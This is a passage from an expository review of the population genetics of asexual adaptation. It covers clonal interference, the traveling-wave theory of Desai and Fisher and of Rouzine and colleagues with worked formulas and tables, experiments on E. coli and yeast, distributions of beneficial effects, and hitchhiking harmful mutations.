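Whether interference matters in these experiments depends on the estimate of the beneficial mutation rate, U. Wilke derived a condition for the onset of interference in a population of size N, N·ln(N) > 1/(2U), and adjusted it for the fluctuating size of laboratory populations. With Gerrish and Lenski's U, interference in *E. coli* becomes important above 47 million cells, slightly more than Lenski's populations contain. With the higher U estimated by Rozen and colleagues, the threshold falls to two million. The higher U fits later evidence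 better, and *Effects of periodic bottlenecks on the dynamics of adaptive evolution* (2024) counts Lenski's experiment among many microbial experiments that clearly violate the assumption that beneficial mutations are rare.

### Testing the theory in simulations

Gerrish and Lenski assumed that every competitor is either the ancestor or a single mutant descended directly from it, and that a new mutation's chance of surviving drift depends only on its advantage over the ancestor. Both assumptions fail once many mutations spread together. A mutation with a 4% advantage should lose to a rival with a 6% advantage, but if one of its carriers gains a second 4% mutation, the double mutant beats the rival. In a large population, a new mutant may also face competitors that are already much fitter than the ancestor, which lowers its chance of surviving its first generations.

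Gerrish and Lenski mentioned good agreement between their theory and simulations but did not report the results. Wilke tested the theory in simulated populations of ten thousand, a hundred thousand and a million, in which harmful mutations were far more common than beneficial ones. The predicted speed agreed very well with the simulated speed over a wide range of mutation rates, but partly because two errors offset each other. When the beneficial mutation rate exceeded about 2 × 10⁻⁵, more mutations took over than the theory predicted, but each was weaker, and the speed is the product of the two quantities. Some of these mutations had probably spread with the help of others in the same lineage.

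Park and colleagues compared the theory with simulations at U = 10⁻⁶ and a mean strength of 2%, without harmful mutations. They found it very accurate, even somewhat beyond the mutation-limited regime. The deviations grew with N, most clearly when they replaced the exponential distribution with one in which very strong mutations are rarer. In that case, the predicted speed flattened as N grew while the simulated speed kept rising, as one would expect if lineages accumulated ordinary mutations to make up for the lack of strong ones. The theory therefore predicts the slowdown of adaptation well in populations of ordinary laboratory size, but it is less accurate about how the winning lineages get ahead.

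### De Visser's experiment

Arjan de Visser, Lenski, Gerrish and two colleagues published the best-known direct test in 1999. They let populations of *E. coli* adapt for 1,000 generations at two population sizes and three mutation rates, each varied over roughly two orders of magnitude. If the populations had been mutation-limited, the speed of adaptation would have risen in proportion to both population size and mutation rate.

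Apart from the populations with the lowest mutation rate, the speed of adaptation changed very little as population size or mutation rate increased. The pattern is clearest in the fitness gains after 200 generations. A higher mutation rate sped up adaptation strongly in the small populations but made little difference in the large ones. This is expected under clonal interference, since the large populations already had more beneficial mutations than they could use.

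The speed of adaptation seemed to reach a hard limit, not just to rise more slowly. Wilke gave two reasons to doubt this. First, de Visser and colleagues plotted speed against the product of population size and mutation rate, but that product alone does not determine speed once lineages interfere. A higher mutation rate also brings more harmful mutations, which can eventually slow adaptation, whereas a larger population does not have this drawback. Second, the experiment used only two population sizes, too few to tell whether speed levels off as population size increases or keeps rising slowly.

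Wilke's other objection was that the large populations may have begun to run out of beneficial mutations. Their adaptation slowed considerably after about 500 generations, which lowered the average over the full 1,000. The theory assumes an endless supply of beneficial mutations, so an experiment in which they run out will show a limit not caused by interference. Large populations would reach that point sooner because they find the strongest mutations earlier. The experiment is good evidence that the linear law fails in large populations of bacteria, but weak evidence for any particular curve in its place.

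An experiment on vesicular stomatitis virus, also published in 1999 by Rosario Miralles and colleagues, leaves the same uncertainty. A curve with a ceiling fitted their rates of adaptation better than a straight line did, but Wilke pointed out that the measured rates do not level off and that a logarithmic curve might fit them equally well. The team also changed the number of viruses infecting each cell along with the population size, so crowding inside cells could have caused part of the slowdown.

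### Evidence of competition

Adaptation could be slower than the linear law predicts for several reasons, so the case for interference also depends on evidence that mutations hold one another back. Cooper (2007), in *Recombination Speeds Adaptation by Reducing Competition between Beneficial Mutations*, tested this by giving *E. coli* a way to exchange genes through recombination. If competition between lineages slows adaptation, recombination should help most where beneficial mutations are common. As predicted, it raised the rate of adaptation about three times more at a high mutation rate than at a low one. Cooper also followed one beneficial mutation that appeared in six of the high-rate populations. Without recombination, it took longer to spread and gave its carriers a smaller advantage in the meantime.

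*Identification and dynamics of a beneficial mutation in a long-term evolution experiment* uses frozen samples to trace a similar case in Lenski's long-term experiment. The mutation raises fitness by about 5%. It was in none of 51 clones from generation 500, 14 of 31 from generation 1,000 and 29 of 30 from generation 1,500. If all its competitors had been ancestral, a 5% advantage would have taken it from 45% to 97% in about 70 generations. Yet 500 generations later, one of the 30 sampled clones still lacked it, which suggests that the remaining competitors had beneficial mutations of their own and were nearly as fit.

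Population size alone does not determine how much interference there is. Pepin and Wichman (2008, *Experimental evolution and genome sequencing reveal variation in levels of clonal interference*) evolved large populations of a bacteria-infecting virus in two environments, one benign and one harsh, that differed in the amount of calcium chloride. They found several competing genotypes in most populations in the benign environment and no sign of interference in the harsh one.

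Sequencing whole populations has since allowed researchers to observe the mutations that lose this competition. *Whole Genome, Whole Population Sequencing Reveals That Loss of Signaling Networks* reports three evolution experiments with yeast in which 74 of the mutations identified, or 63%, became rarer after reaching a peak. Of those 74, 42 had disappeared by the end. Losses on this scale support Gerrish and Lenski's account of interference. However, their assumption that each competitor carries a single mutation fit the data poorly, because 91% of the mutations that reached a frequency above 10% shared a clone with at least one other.

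## The traveling wave of accumulating mutations

Desai and Fisher's model lets each lineage acquire many mutations, whereas Gerrish and Lenski's allows only one. Desai and Fisher give every beneficial mutation the same advantage s, so a lineage gets ahead only by collecting more of them than its rivals.

In a population that adapts in this way, a plot of how many individuals carry each number of beneficial mutations forms a hump. As the population adapts, the hump moves toward higher fitness and keeps its shape, like a traveling wave. In *The traveling wave approach to asexual evolution*, Rouzine, Brunet and Wilke (2007) trace this idea to Tsimring and colleagues, who in 1996 applied physicists' equations for moving waves to the distribution of fitness in a population.

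### How the wave forms

Suppose ten million identical individuals begin to adapt, with s = 0.02 and U = 10⁻⁶ as in the earlier examples. Ten beneficial mutants arise each generation and about one in fifty survives drift, so single mutants establish almost at once. By about generation 380 they number a million, a tenth of the population, and one of them has produced the first double mutant whose lineage will last. Double mutants grow 4% faster than the ancestor and their mutant offspring are more likely to survive drift, so the first lasting triple mutant appears after a shorter wait.

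The waits stop shrinking because the average fitness of the population also rises. The single mutants soon outnumber the ancestors, which raises the average by s and lowers every lineage's advantage over it by s. After a few such steps, the average rises as fast as the front advances, and the fitness distribution settles into a steady shape.

Desai and Fisher divide this distribution into a bulk and a nose. The bulk contains nearly everyone, in lineages so large that chance hardly matters and selection determines how they grow and shrink. The nose contains the few fittest individuals, where chance matters a great deal because a lineage of ten can easily die out. The lead, q, is how many more beneficial mutations the class that is just establishing carries than the average individual. That class is one mutation beyond the fittest class already established. The lead corresponds to a fitness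 advantage of qs.

The front advances more slowly before the steady state, while the lead is still growing. Desai and Fisher show that this slow phase lasts longer than the population takes to gain q mutations in the steady state. For the population of ten million, it lasts more than 800 generations. A 1,000-generation laboratory experiment that starts from a single clone may therefore spend most of its time in the slow phase.

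### Two clocks

The speed of adaptation follows from separate estimates of how fast the bulk and the nose of the wave move. In a steady state the two speeds must be equal, which determines the lead.

The bulk moves because the class at the nose eventually becomes the majority. A newly established class has about 1/(qs) members, for the same reason that a single mutation is fairly safe at about 1/s carriers. It grows at rate qs at first and more slowly as the average catches up, so its growth rate over the whole climb averages about qs/2. It reaches the size of the population after about 2·ln(Nqs)/(qs) generations. By then the average fitness has risen by qs, which gives a speed of

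v ≈ (qs)² / (2·ln(Ns)),

if one ignores the q inside the logarithm, where it makes little difference.

The nose moves because its members produce new mutants. The class at the nose grows roughly as e^(qst)/(qs), each member produces a beneficial mutant with probability U per generation, and each of these survives drift with probability of about qs. The first lasting mutant therefore appears after about ln(s/U)/(qs) generations, again leaving out a q inside the logarithm. Each new class moves the nose forward by s, so

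v ≈ qs² / ln(s/U).

A larger lead speeds up both clocks, but it speeds up the bulk more, because q enters the first formula squared and the second only once. If the lead is too large, the bulk moves faster than the nose and the lead shrinks. If the lead is too small, the nose outruns the bulk and the lead grows. The speeds are equal when

q ≈ 2·ln(Ns) / ln(s/U),

and putting this value into either formula gives

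v ≈ 2s²·ln(Ns) / ln²(s/U).

This estimate is too high at ordinary population sizes, because it lets the class at the nose grow at the full rate qs until the next class establishes. In the steady state, the average moves forward one step in each interval between establishments. A class that has just established is therefore only q − 1 steps ahead of the average, and it grows at (q − 1)s during the interval in which it produces the next class. That interval is

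τ ≈ ln(s/U) / ((q − 1)s).

In the following intervals the class grows at (q − 2)s, then (q − 3)s, and so on down to s, after which it is itself the average. The sum of 1, 2, 3 and so on up to q − 1 is q(q − 1)/2, so the class reaches the size of the population when q(q − 1)sτ/2 equals about ln(Ns). Combining this with the expression for τ gives the same lead as before but a lower speed:

v ≈ s²·[2·ln(Ns) − ln(s/U)] / ln²(s/U).

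In terms of the lead q, the speed formula simplifies to (q − 1)·s²/ln(s/U). At q = 2, where the wave theory begins, the speed is s²/ln(s/U). This is also the maximum speed in the Crow–Kimura–Felsenstein formula, which follows a population only as far as double mutants. Each further mutation of lead adds the same amount to the speed.

The derivation requires selection to be much stronger than drift (Ns far above 1) and the beneficial mutation rate to be far below the advantage each mutation gives (U far below s). It also requires a lead of at least 2. Below that, the class at the nose stops growing exponentially before it produces the next class, and the crossover formula for overlapping sweeps applies instead.

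The wave also obeys Ronald Fisher's theorem that the speed of adaptation equals the variance in fitness. Desai and Fisher check that the variance of their bell-shaped bulk gives the same speed. The theorem alone can't predict the speed because it doesn't determine the variance. New mutations at the nose sustain the variance, but only after their lineages have grown large, and by then the mutations that will sustain it next are arising further ahead. Theories that track the variance directly therefore become unwieldy, because they also have to track the skewness of the distribution and finer and finer details of its shape. Desai and Fisher estimate that capturing the nose in this way takes at least 2·ln(Ns) such quantities, or about 24 in a population of ten million.

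### The worked example above a million

With s = 0.02 and U = 10⁻⁶, ln(s/U) is 9.9. A population of a million has a lead of exactly 2, which is the boundary between the crossover formula and the wave formula. Felsenstein's version of the crossover formula, with Desai and Fisher's survival chance of s in place of 2s, gives 3.8 × 10⁻⁵, and the wave formula gives 4.0 × 10⁻⁵. The table uses the crossover value for the first row and the wave formula for the others.

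| Population size | Lead, q | Generations per mutation gained | Speed of adaptation | Linear law |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁶ | 2.0 | 520 | 3.8 × 10⁻⁵ | 4.0 × 10⁻⁴ |
| 10⁷ | 2.5 | 340 | 5.9 × 10⁻⁵ | 4.0 × 10⁻³ |
| 10⁸ | 2.9 | 260 | 7.8 × 10⁻⁵ | 4.0 × 10⁻² |
| 10⁹ | 3.4 | 210 | 9.7 × 10⁻⁵ | 4.0 × 10⁻¹ |

Population growth from a million to a billion makes adaptation about 2.5 times faster. In the same example, growth from a thousand to a million, also a thousandfold increase, makes it 96 times faster. The linear law overestimates the speed tenfold at a population of a million and about 4,000-fold at a billion.

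A population of a million needs about 2,600 generations to raise its growth rate by 0.1, and a population of a billion needs about 1,000. For bacteria that divide every half hour, those times are 54 and 22 days. These estimates assume the wave has already reached its steady shape.

The formulas also give the wave's shape. In the population of a billion, a new class at the nose has about 15 members when it establishes. The class behind it has about 300,000, and the next about 90 million. Most of the remaining individuals are in the class behind that. The standard deviation of fitness is about 0.01, half the effect of one mutation, so almost everyone is within a step or so of the average. The individuals at the nose, who determine the wave's speed, are 0.07 ahead of the average, or about seven standard deviations.

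### Why most mutations go to waste

In a population of ten million, about 3,400 beneficial mutants arise in the 340 generations the wave takes to move one step. Only about 20 of them arise in the class at the nose, and almost all the others arise in the bulk. On average, one of the 20 survives drift and founds the next class.

A mutant in the bulk can have an ordinary advantage and still die out. Suppose it arises in an individual of average fitness just after the average has moved, and has a 2% advantage. If it survives drift, its lineage grows for 340 generations to about 43,000 members, or 0.4% of the population. Then the average moves up by 2%, which removes the lineage's advantage, and when the average moves again the lineage starts to shrink. Its members could gain further mutations, but they would have to overtake the nose, which also keeps moving.

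A larger population raises the speed by increasing the nose's lead, not by giving it more mutations. In the population of a billion, about 200,000 beneficial mutants arise in the 210 generations of one step, 60 times as many as in the population of ten million, but only about 15 of them are needed to advance the nose. In a larger population, a class at the nose has to multiply further before it becomes the majority, so selection takes longer to raise the average and the nose has more time to move ahead. With a larger lead, the individuals at the nose outgrow the rest by a wider margin and produce the next class sooner.

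Desai and Fisher point out that the linear law holds for a population of any size if its members exchange genes completely freely. The gap between the last two columns of the table is therefore also the largest gain that gene exchange could bring.

Some mutations in the bulk spread to the whole population, but only because descendants of the individual in which they arose happened to reach the nose. Several mutations can then become universal at the same moment, when the last lineage without them dies out. Park and colleagues simulated populations from a thousand to a hundred million, with s = 0.02 and U = 10⁻⁶, and found that the average number of mutations that became universal together rose roughly with the logarithm of the population size. In a mutation-limited population that number is close to one.

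### Why size and mutation rate count separately

In the mutation-limited regime, N and U affect the speed only through their product, the mutation supply NU. In the traveling wave, they affect it separately. Population size affects how long a class takes to grow from the nose to the majority, through ln(Ns), and the mutation rate affects how long the next mutant takes to appear at the nose, through ln(s/U).

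Three populations with the same mutation supply of 10 per generation show the difference, with s = 0.02 throughout.

| Population size | Beneficial mutation rate, U | Speed of adaptation |
|---|---|---|
| 10⁶ | 10⁻⁵ | 8.5 × 10⁻⁵ |
| 10⁷ | 10⁻⁶ | 5.9 × 10⁻⁵ |
| 10⁸ | 10⁻⁷ | 4.5 × 10⁻⁵ |

The smallest population adapts almost twice as fast as the largest. For the population in the middle row, a tenfold increase in size would raise the speed by about a third, and the same increase in the mutation rate would double it. A higher mutation rate shortens every wait at the nose, and its effect is larger than that of population size because the formula squares the logarithm of s/U.

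Both effects are still much weaker than under the linear law, where either change would raise the speed tenfold. The result also supports Wilke's objection to plotting de Visser's measurements against NU.

### Why models without chance predict a runaway

In large populations, a model that ignores chance and treats the number of individuals in each class as a continuous quantity works well for harmful mutations. It fails for beneficial mutations at any realistic population size, for reasons Desai and Fisher explain.

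In such a model, a population of a million with U = 10⁻⁶ contains about a millionth of a double mutant after two generations. A real population can't contain a fraction of an individual, but in the equations this fraction grows at 4% per generation and reaches one whole individual after about 350 generations, without any further mutation. Triple mutants start from a far smaller fraction but grow at 6%. Classes with more mutations start from even smaller fractions and grow even faster, so they soon dominate the population.

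The equations have an exact solution if mutation and selection act continuously in time. If all individuals start out identical, the average number of beneficial mutations rises at a rate of U·e^(st) per generation. With s = 0.02 and U = 10⁻⁶, the average rises by one mutation every 45 generations at generation 500, one per generation at about generation 690, and 485 per generation at generation 1,000. In the finite population of a billion in the table, it rises by one every 210 generations and does not speed up after the wave has formed.

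Tsimring and colleagues avoided the runaway by switching off selection wherever a class would contain less than one individual. With that cutoff, the wave settles at a finite speed that depends on the population size. Desai and Fisher replaced the cutoff with a calculation of how long a new class takes to arise and grow large enough that it is unlikely to die out by chance. A class occasionally establishes much sooner than average but almost never much later, because the class that produces the mutants is growing exponentially.

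### How the versions of the theory compare

Igor Rouzine, John Wakeley and John Coffin published a wave theory in 2003, with the evolution of HIV in mind. They treated the population as a smooth wave except for its fittest class, which they modeled using genetic drift. Desai and Fisher report that the 2003 formulas differ from theirs by 50% to 250% for the population sizes and mutation rates that interested them. They add that the two theories agree, apart from factors inside the logarithms, once some algebraic errors in the earlier work are corrected.

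Rouzine and colleagues revised that theory in two ways. The size of the fittest class rises and falls in a sawtooth pattern as each new class takes over from the last, and they matched the smooth wave to the middle of the sawtooth instead of its lowest point. They also corrected for the error of treating separate classes as a smooth curve. Their formula overestimated simulated speeds by 15 to 25% before the second correction, which brought it significantly closer to the simulations.

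Their formula relates population size to V, the number of mutations that the population gains per generation, which is v/s. For moderately fast adaptation it is

ln N ≈ (V/2s)·[ln²(V/(eU)) + 1] − ½·ln[s²U / (V·ln(V/U))].

One can calculate N directly from V, but finding V for a given N requires a numerical solution. The next table compares the resulting speeds, in units of 10⁻⁵, with two results from Desai and Fisher. The second column repeats the speeds given earlier. The third comes from solving their equations while keeping the smaller terms inside the logarithms, which the simple formula omits.

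| Population size | Desai and Fisher, simple formula | Desai and Fisher, full equations | Rouzine and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁶ | 3.8 | 6.5 | 7.2 |
| 10⁷ | 5.9 | 8.5 | 9.7 |
| 10⁸ | 7.8 | 10.4 | 12.0 |
| 10⁹ | 9.7 | 12.4 | 14.3 |

The predicted speeds differ by nearly a factor of two at a population size of a million and by about half at a billion. The theories are accurate when the logarithms are large, and at a value of 9.9 the omitted terms still matter. The formula of Rouzine and colleagues also assumes a long tail ahead of the average, but the tail here is only one to three mutations long.

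Desai and Fisher simulated their model and found good agreement, although the theory slightly underestimated the speed and the lead. Rouzine and colleagues point out that the simple formula, which one of the published comparisons used, happens to be more accurate than the full equations it comes from. The absolute speeds in the worked example are therefore uncertain by perhaps a factor of two. The effect of population size is much less uncertain, since a thousandfold increase speeds up adaptation by a factor of 2.5 in the first set of results, 1.9 in the second and 2.0 in the third.

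### Simulations up to 10³⁰⁰ individuals

Park and colleagues tested the theories at the same values of s and U in populations as large as 10³⁰⁰. This was possible because every mutation in the model has the same effect, so the computer stores only the number of individuals in each fitness class, and the number of classes grows only with the logarithm of the population size. The program drew whole numbers of offspring at random for small classes and used a bell-curve approximation for large ones. The method does not work when mutations differ in strength, because there are then too many fitness values to track.

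In moderately large populations, the formulas of Desai and Fisher and of Rouzine and colleagues matched the simulations about equally well. In extremely large ones, the formula of Rouzine and colleagues was clearly better. For 10³⁰⁰ individuals, the simple formula of Desai and Fisher gives a speed of 5.6 × 10⁻³, or one mutation every 3.6 generations, and the formula of Rouzine and colleagues gives 4.2 × 10⁻³, or one every 4.7 generations. The Crow–Kimura–Felsenstein formula still gives 4.0 × 10⁻⁵, which is a hundred times too low.

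The difference comes from the logarithm in the denominator. In the simple formula it is ln(s/U), which does not change as the population grows. In the formula of Rouzine and colleagues it is ln(V/(eU)), which rises slowly because V does. Their approximation for extremely large populations makes this explicit:

V ≈ 2s·ln(N√(sU)) / ln²[(s/U)·ln(N√(sU))].

The denominator thus also contains ln N, inside a second logarithm. In the limit of very large N, the speed grows as ln N divided by the square of ln(ln N), a little more slowly than ln N.

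According to Park and colleagues, it is still unknown which of these limits is correct. Yu, Etheridge and Cuthbertson proved that the speed grows at least as fast as (ln N)^(1−δ) for any positive δ, but both candidates satisfy that condition. Park and colleagues doubt that simulation can settle the question, since simulating populations of 10³⁰⁰ did not. The choice between the limits matters little at ordinary population sizes, because the squared logarithm in the denominator rises by only about a fifth between a million and a billion individuals.

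### Two meanings of saturation

Biologists often say that adaptation saturates in large populations, which can mean either that its speed increases very slowly with population size or that it has reached a maximum. In the wave theory, the increase becomes very slow early on, but the speed practically never reaches a maximum.

Each tenfold increase in population size adds the same amount to the speed, 1.9 × 10⁻⁵ in the example. This increment is half the speed of a population of a million but only a fifth of the speed of a population of a billion. A rise this slow could explain the apparent limit in de Visser's experiment.

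A true maximum exists in the Wright–Fisher model, where generations do not overlap. Each individual in it can gain at most one mutation per generation, so the speed cannot exceed s, which is 0.02 in the example and 200 times the speed of a population of a billion. Park and colleagues worked out how large a population must be to reach it. In an infinite population, some individuals have gained a mutation in every single generation. They are ln(1/U)/s mutations ahead of the average, or about 690 in the example, and they make up a fraction exp(−(ln U)²/(2s)) of the population. A finite population can keep up with an infinite one only if it contains at least one such individual, which requires

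N ≈ exp((ln U)² / (2s)).

With s = 0.02 and U = 10⁻⁶, this is about 10²⁰⁷², compared with the earlier figure of 10¹⁴³⁹ for U = 10⁻⁵. Both are far larger than the number of atoms in the observable universe, roughly 10⁸⁰.

The maximum comes from the model's fixed generations. If generations overlap, an individual's offspring can themselves reproduce well within an average generation, so there is no limit of one mutation per generation. According to Park and colleagues, the speed in such models keeps rising with ln N, however large the population is.

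### The yeast experiment

In work published in 2007, Desai, Fisher and the biologist Andrew Murray tested the theory by letting asexual populations of budding yeast adapt to a medium with little glucose. They varied the population size, and they varied the mutation rate by using both ordinary strains and mutators, which mutate more often. They inferred a beneficial mutation rate of about 3 × 10⁻⁶ in the ordinary strains and about ten times that in the mutators, with each beneficial mutation typically giving an advantage of a percent or less.

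For a population of ten million and an advantage of 1%, the wave formula predicts a lead of 2.9 mutations in the ordinary strain and 4.0 in the mutator. Triple or quadruple mutants should therefore be present before the single mutants have taken over. The formula also predicts that the mutator will adapt 2.3 times as fast as the ordinary strain, while the linear law predicts ten times as fast.

Earlier experiments such as de Visser's could not distinguish this theory from Gerrish and Lenski's, because both predict that the linear law fails in large populations. The yeast experiment could, because the team also measured how much fitness varied within each population. If strong mutations took over one at a time, a population would be nearly uniform except during occasional sweeps. If many mutations of moderate strength accumulated together, the population would always contain a wide range of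 fitness, and that range would grow with population size and mutation rate.

The measurements fitted the second picture. Both the speed and the lead changed with population size and mutation rate as the wave theory predicted. Average fitness rose smoothly, without the large jumps that rare strong mutations would cause. The team concluded that competition between single mutations could explain the combined data only if several parameters were finely tuned.

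Because the populations started as single clones, the team had to compare the data with predictions for the slow early phase as well as the steady wave. Desai and Fisher note that the result comes from one set of experiments, in one organism under one selective condition, and expect that single strong mutations might matter more elsewhere. Their simplest model cannot be used to predict when, because it assumes that all mutations are equally strong.

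## Unequal benefits, high mutation rates and harmful mutations

The simplest wave theory treats all beneficial mutations as equally strong and ignores harmful mutations, which far outnumber beneficial ones. Some populations also mutate so often that a lineage collects many tiny changes before selection can act on any of them. Each of these complications changes how much a population gains from growing or from mutating more often.

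### Why the winners cluster around one strength

Weak mutations are common, but the lineages that carry them usually lose to fitter ones, and very strong mutations hardly ever arise. Desai and Fisher therefore expected most adaptation to come from mutations of one intermediate strength, the predominant effect.

Fogle, Nagle and Desai (2008), in *Clonal Interference, Multiple Mutations, and Adaptation in Large Asexual Populations*, tested this in simulations. They drew the advantages of new mutations from distributions of the form

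ρ(s) ∝ exp(−(s/s₀)^β),

where s₀ sets the typical advantage and β sets how quickly stronger mutations become rare. With β = 1 the distribution is exponential. A smaller β gives a heavier tail, with more very strong mutations, and a larger β gives a lighter one. The team weighted each mutation that took over by its advantage, to measure how much it contributed to adaptation. For every β they tried, most of the contribution came from a narrow range of strengths, except when the population or the mutation rate was small.

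Weak mutations rarely took over, but they did so more often than Gerrish and Lenski's theory predicts, presumably because some of them spread in the same lineage as a strong one. When β was above 1, the strongest mutations also did worse than they would have alone, because lineages with several ordinary mutations could beat them.

Good and Desai (2014), in *Deleterious passengers in adapting populations*, give formulas for the predominant effect, building on work they published with three colleagues in 2012. Let x_c be the growth-rate advantage of the nose over the population average. A lineage that far ahead can take over without another mutation, and the chance of success falls steeply for lineages further back. A mutation helps more if it moves its carrier closer to x_c, so the contribution of mutations with advantage s is roughly proportional to

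ρ(s) · exp((x_c·s − s²/2)/v).

The first factor falls as s grows, because stronger mutations are rarer. The second rises until s reaches x_c. Their product peaks at

s* = x_c + v·(d ln ρ/ds),

which is below x_c because ρ falls with s. For an exponential distribution the peak is a bell curve with a standard deviation of √v. The effective mutation rate U* is the rate at which mutations inside this peak arise.

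In the earlier example, benefits follow an exponential distribution with a mean of 2%, U = 10⁻⁶ and the population is ten million. For these values, Good and Desai's equations give a predominant effect of about 11%, with a standard deviation of 2.6 percentage points, and an effective mutation rate of 1.3 × 10⁻⁸. The population adapts almost as if its only beneficial mutations gave an 11% benefit and arose in one birth in 80 million. Its speed is 6.9 × 10⁻⁴, nine times that of a population whose mutations all give a benefit of exactly 2%.

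### When one strength and one rate are enough

The equal-benefit theory can describe a population with unequal benefits by using an effective pair of s* and U*, but the pair changes with population size. In the example, growth from ten million to a billion raises the predominant effect from 11% to 18% and lowers its mutation rate to 6 × 10⁻¹⁰. The theory predicts that this hundredfold growth speeds up adaptation 2.6 times with the updated values, but only 1.7 times with the values for ten million. An experimenter who fits one strength and one rate at a single population size will therefore underestimate the benefit of growth.

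The equal-benefit wave also moves too steadily. In *Emergent Neutrality in Adaptive Asexual Evolution* (2011), Schiffels, Szöllősi and colleagues simulated populations with unequal benefits and found that a few strong mutations dominated at any one time. The fitness distribution kept changing shape, and adaptation came in bursts. The bursts were strongest with β = 1/2 and weaker with β = 2, but they did not fade with larger genomes, which increased the supply of mutations.

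Gerrish and Lenski's theory identifies the strong mutations that dominate when the distribution of benefits has a heavy tail, but its limit of one mutation per winning lineage is too strict. In simulations by Fogle and colleagues, the fittest individuals in some populations were ahead of the average by three to five mutations of the predominant size, even when the tail was exponential or heavier.

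### Heavier tails reward size more

Gerrish and Lenski's theory also shows why the tail matters. If M beneficial mutations compete during a sweep, the best of them has an advantage of about s₀·(ln M)^(1/β). It needs a time proportional to ln(N)/s to take over. The speed is the advantage divided by that time, so it is proportional to s²/ln(N). M grows in proportion to N, so in very large populations ln(M) and ln(N) grow at nearly the same rate, and

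v ∝ (ln N)^(2/β − 1).

The speed of adaptation grows as the cube of ln N with β = 1/2, and as ln N itself with β = 1, as Wilke found. With β = 2, the formula predicts that larger populations adapt no faster, and with still lighter tails it predicts that they adapt more slowly. Both predictions are wrong, because lineages can also accumulate several ordinary mutations. Neher (2013), in *Genetic draft, selective interference, and population genetics of rapid adaptation*, therefore considers Gerrish and Lenski's picture reasonable for tails heavier than exponential and the wave picture appropriate for lighter ones. With exponential distributions, strong mutations in individuals that are already fairly fit contribute most to adaptation.

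The law also understates the benefit of growth at ordinary population sizes, because M is far smaller than N, so its logarithm rises by a larger proportion as the population grows. The next table therefore uses Good and Desai's equations, with U = 10⁻⁶ and s₀ = 2%. It leaves out β = 1/2 because the winning mutations would have advantages far too large for these equations, which assume small ones.

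| Advantages of new mutations | Predominant effect at 10⁷ | Predominant effect at 10⁹ | Speed at 10⁷ | Speed at 10⁹ | Gain from growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 2% | 2% | 2% | 7.7 × 10⁻⁵ | 1.2 × 10⁻⁴ | 1.5-fold |
| Bell-curve tail (β = 2) | 3.6% | 4.4% | 1.1 × 10⁻⁴ | 2.0 × 10⁻⁴ | 1.8-fold |
| Exponential tail (β = 1) | 11% | 18% | 6.9 × 10⁻⁴ | 1.8 × 10⁻³ | 2.6-fold |

Even with an exponential tail, a hundredfold larger population adapts less than three times as fast. The shape of the tail has a much larger effect, changing the absolute speed by a factor of nine to fifteen between the first and last rows.

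The tail is also the hardest part of the distribution to measure, because the mutations in it are rare. Frenkel, Good and Desai (2014), in *The Fates of Mutant Lineages and the Distribution of Fitness Effects*, studied it indirectly by tracking which lineages were outcompeted. They introduced marked yeast lineages with advantages of about 3, 4, 5 and 7% into hundreds of populations with an effective size of 100,000. Without new mutations, every marked lineage would have taken over. The 7% lineage always took over, and the 5% lineage did in 84% of populations. Lineages with smaller advantages often rose and then declined, which meant that fitter competitors had arisen.

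The team compared these histories with simulations. An exponential distribution of mutation strengths fitted significantly better than one in which all mutations were equally strong or one in which all strengths up to a maximum were equally common. They tested only these simple distributions and excluded more than a third of their populations, mostly because some yeast evolved a form of coexistence that the model does not include.

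According to Good and Desai, the estimates from this work are a mean advantage of 0.9% and a beneficial mutation rate of 10⁻⁴. At the size of the experimental populations, their equations give a predominant effect of about 4%, arising at about 4.5 × 10⁻⁶ per generation. Beneficial mutations of average size therefore have little influence on this yeast's adaptation. The estimated beneficial mutation rate is also more than twenty times higher here if one counts all beneficial mutations rather than only those near the predominant effect.

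β may vary within a species. MacLean and Buckling's results suggest that the distribution of beneficial effects has a heavier tail in badly impaired bacteria, so a poorly adapted population may gain more from being large than a well-adapted one would.

### When mutations outpace selection

The theory so far requires U to be far below s, so that each lineage gains mutations one at a time. When U is much larger than s, a lineage gains many tiny changes before selection has much effect on any of them. If these changes help and harm equally often, the lineage's fitness takes a random walk whose variance grows by Us² per generation. Mutation then spreads fitness out by diffusion, with a diffusion constant of D = Us²/2.

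Let f(x) be the share of the population whose growth rate differs from the average by x. For a wave of steady shape,

−v·f′ = x·f + D·f″.

The left side is the change due to the moving average, x·f is selection and D·f″ is the spreading. The solution is a bell curve near the average, with a nose at x_c = v²/(4D). At the nose the density is lower than in the middle by a factor of about exp(v³/(24D²)). The wave ends where it runs out of individuals, which happens when that factor reaches about N·D^(1/3). Therefore

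v ≈ [24·D²·ln(N·D^(1/3))]^(1/3).

Neher gives the same dependence without the constant, v ∝ (Us²)^(2/3)·(ln(N·D^(1/3)))^(1/3), and credits it to Cohen and colleagues. The speed rises only with the cube root of the logarithm of population size. With s = 0.0001 and U = 0.01, a population of a million adapts at 7.1 × 10⁻⁷ and a population of a billion at 9.2 × 10⁻⁷, so a thousandfold increase in size raises the speed by 29%. If helpful changes outnumber harmful ones, mutation also raises average fitness directly, at a rate that does not depend on N.

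Neher states that this formula holds when s is far below U, but the equation sets a stricter condition. Spreading resembles diffusion only if each step is short compared with the distance over which the density changes. Near the nose, this requires U to exceed about 6·ln(N·D^(1/3)) times s. In the example, U is 100 times s, above the minimum of 35 times s for a million individuals and 77 times s for a billion. A population that keeps growing eventually becomes too large for the formula to hold.

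The derivation is least reliable at the nose, because the smooth density there represents fewer than one individual. In 2011, Oskar Hallatschek devised a solvable version of the wave that includes chance at the nose, but Schiffels and colleagues note that its population size fluctuates strongly.

### Harmful mutations that hitchhike

Selection normally removes a harmful mutation that reduces fitness by s_d in about 1/s_d generations. Without beneficial mutations, a population of N = 10 million should fix almost no mutations that reduce fitness by much more than 1/(2N), or one part in 20 million.

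Adaptation changes this because a harmful mutation can spread with a beneficial one in the same lineage. Good and Desai call the beneficial mutation the driver and the harmful one the passenger. They compare 1/s_d, the time selection needs to remove the passenger, with T, the time it takes to settle which individual's descendants will make up the whole population. A passenger that arises in that individual becomes universal if selection fails to remove it within T, so the largest cost that escapes selection is about 1/T.

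In a small population, T is the time drift takes, about 2N generations. When beneficial mutations take over one at a time, T is the wait between them, and the largest fitness loss a passenger mutation can cause and still persist is 2NUs. This limit rises with N, so larger populations keep passengers that are more harmful. In the traveling wave, T is the time it takes for the nose's fitness to become the population average, about ln(s/U)/s, and the limit no longer depends much on N.

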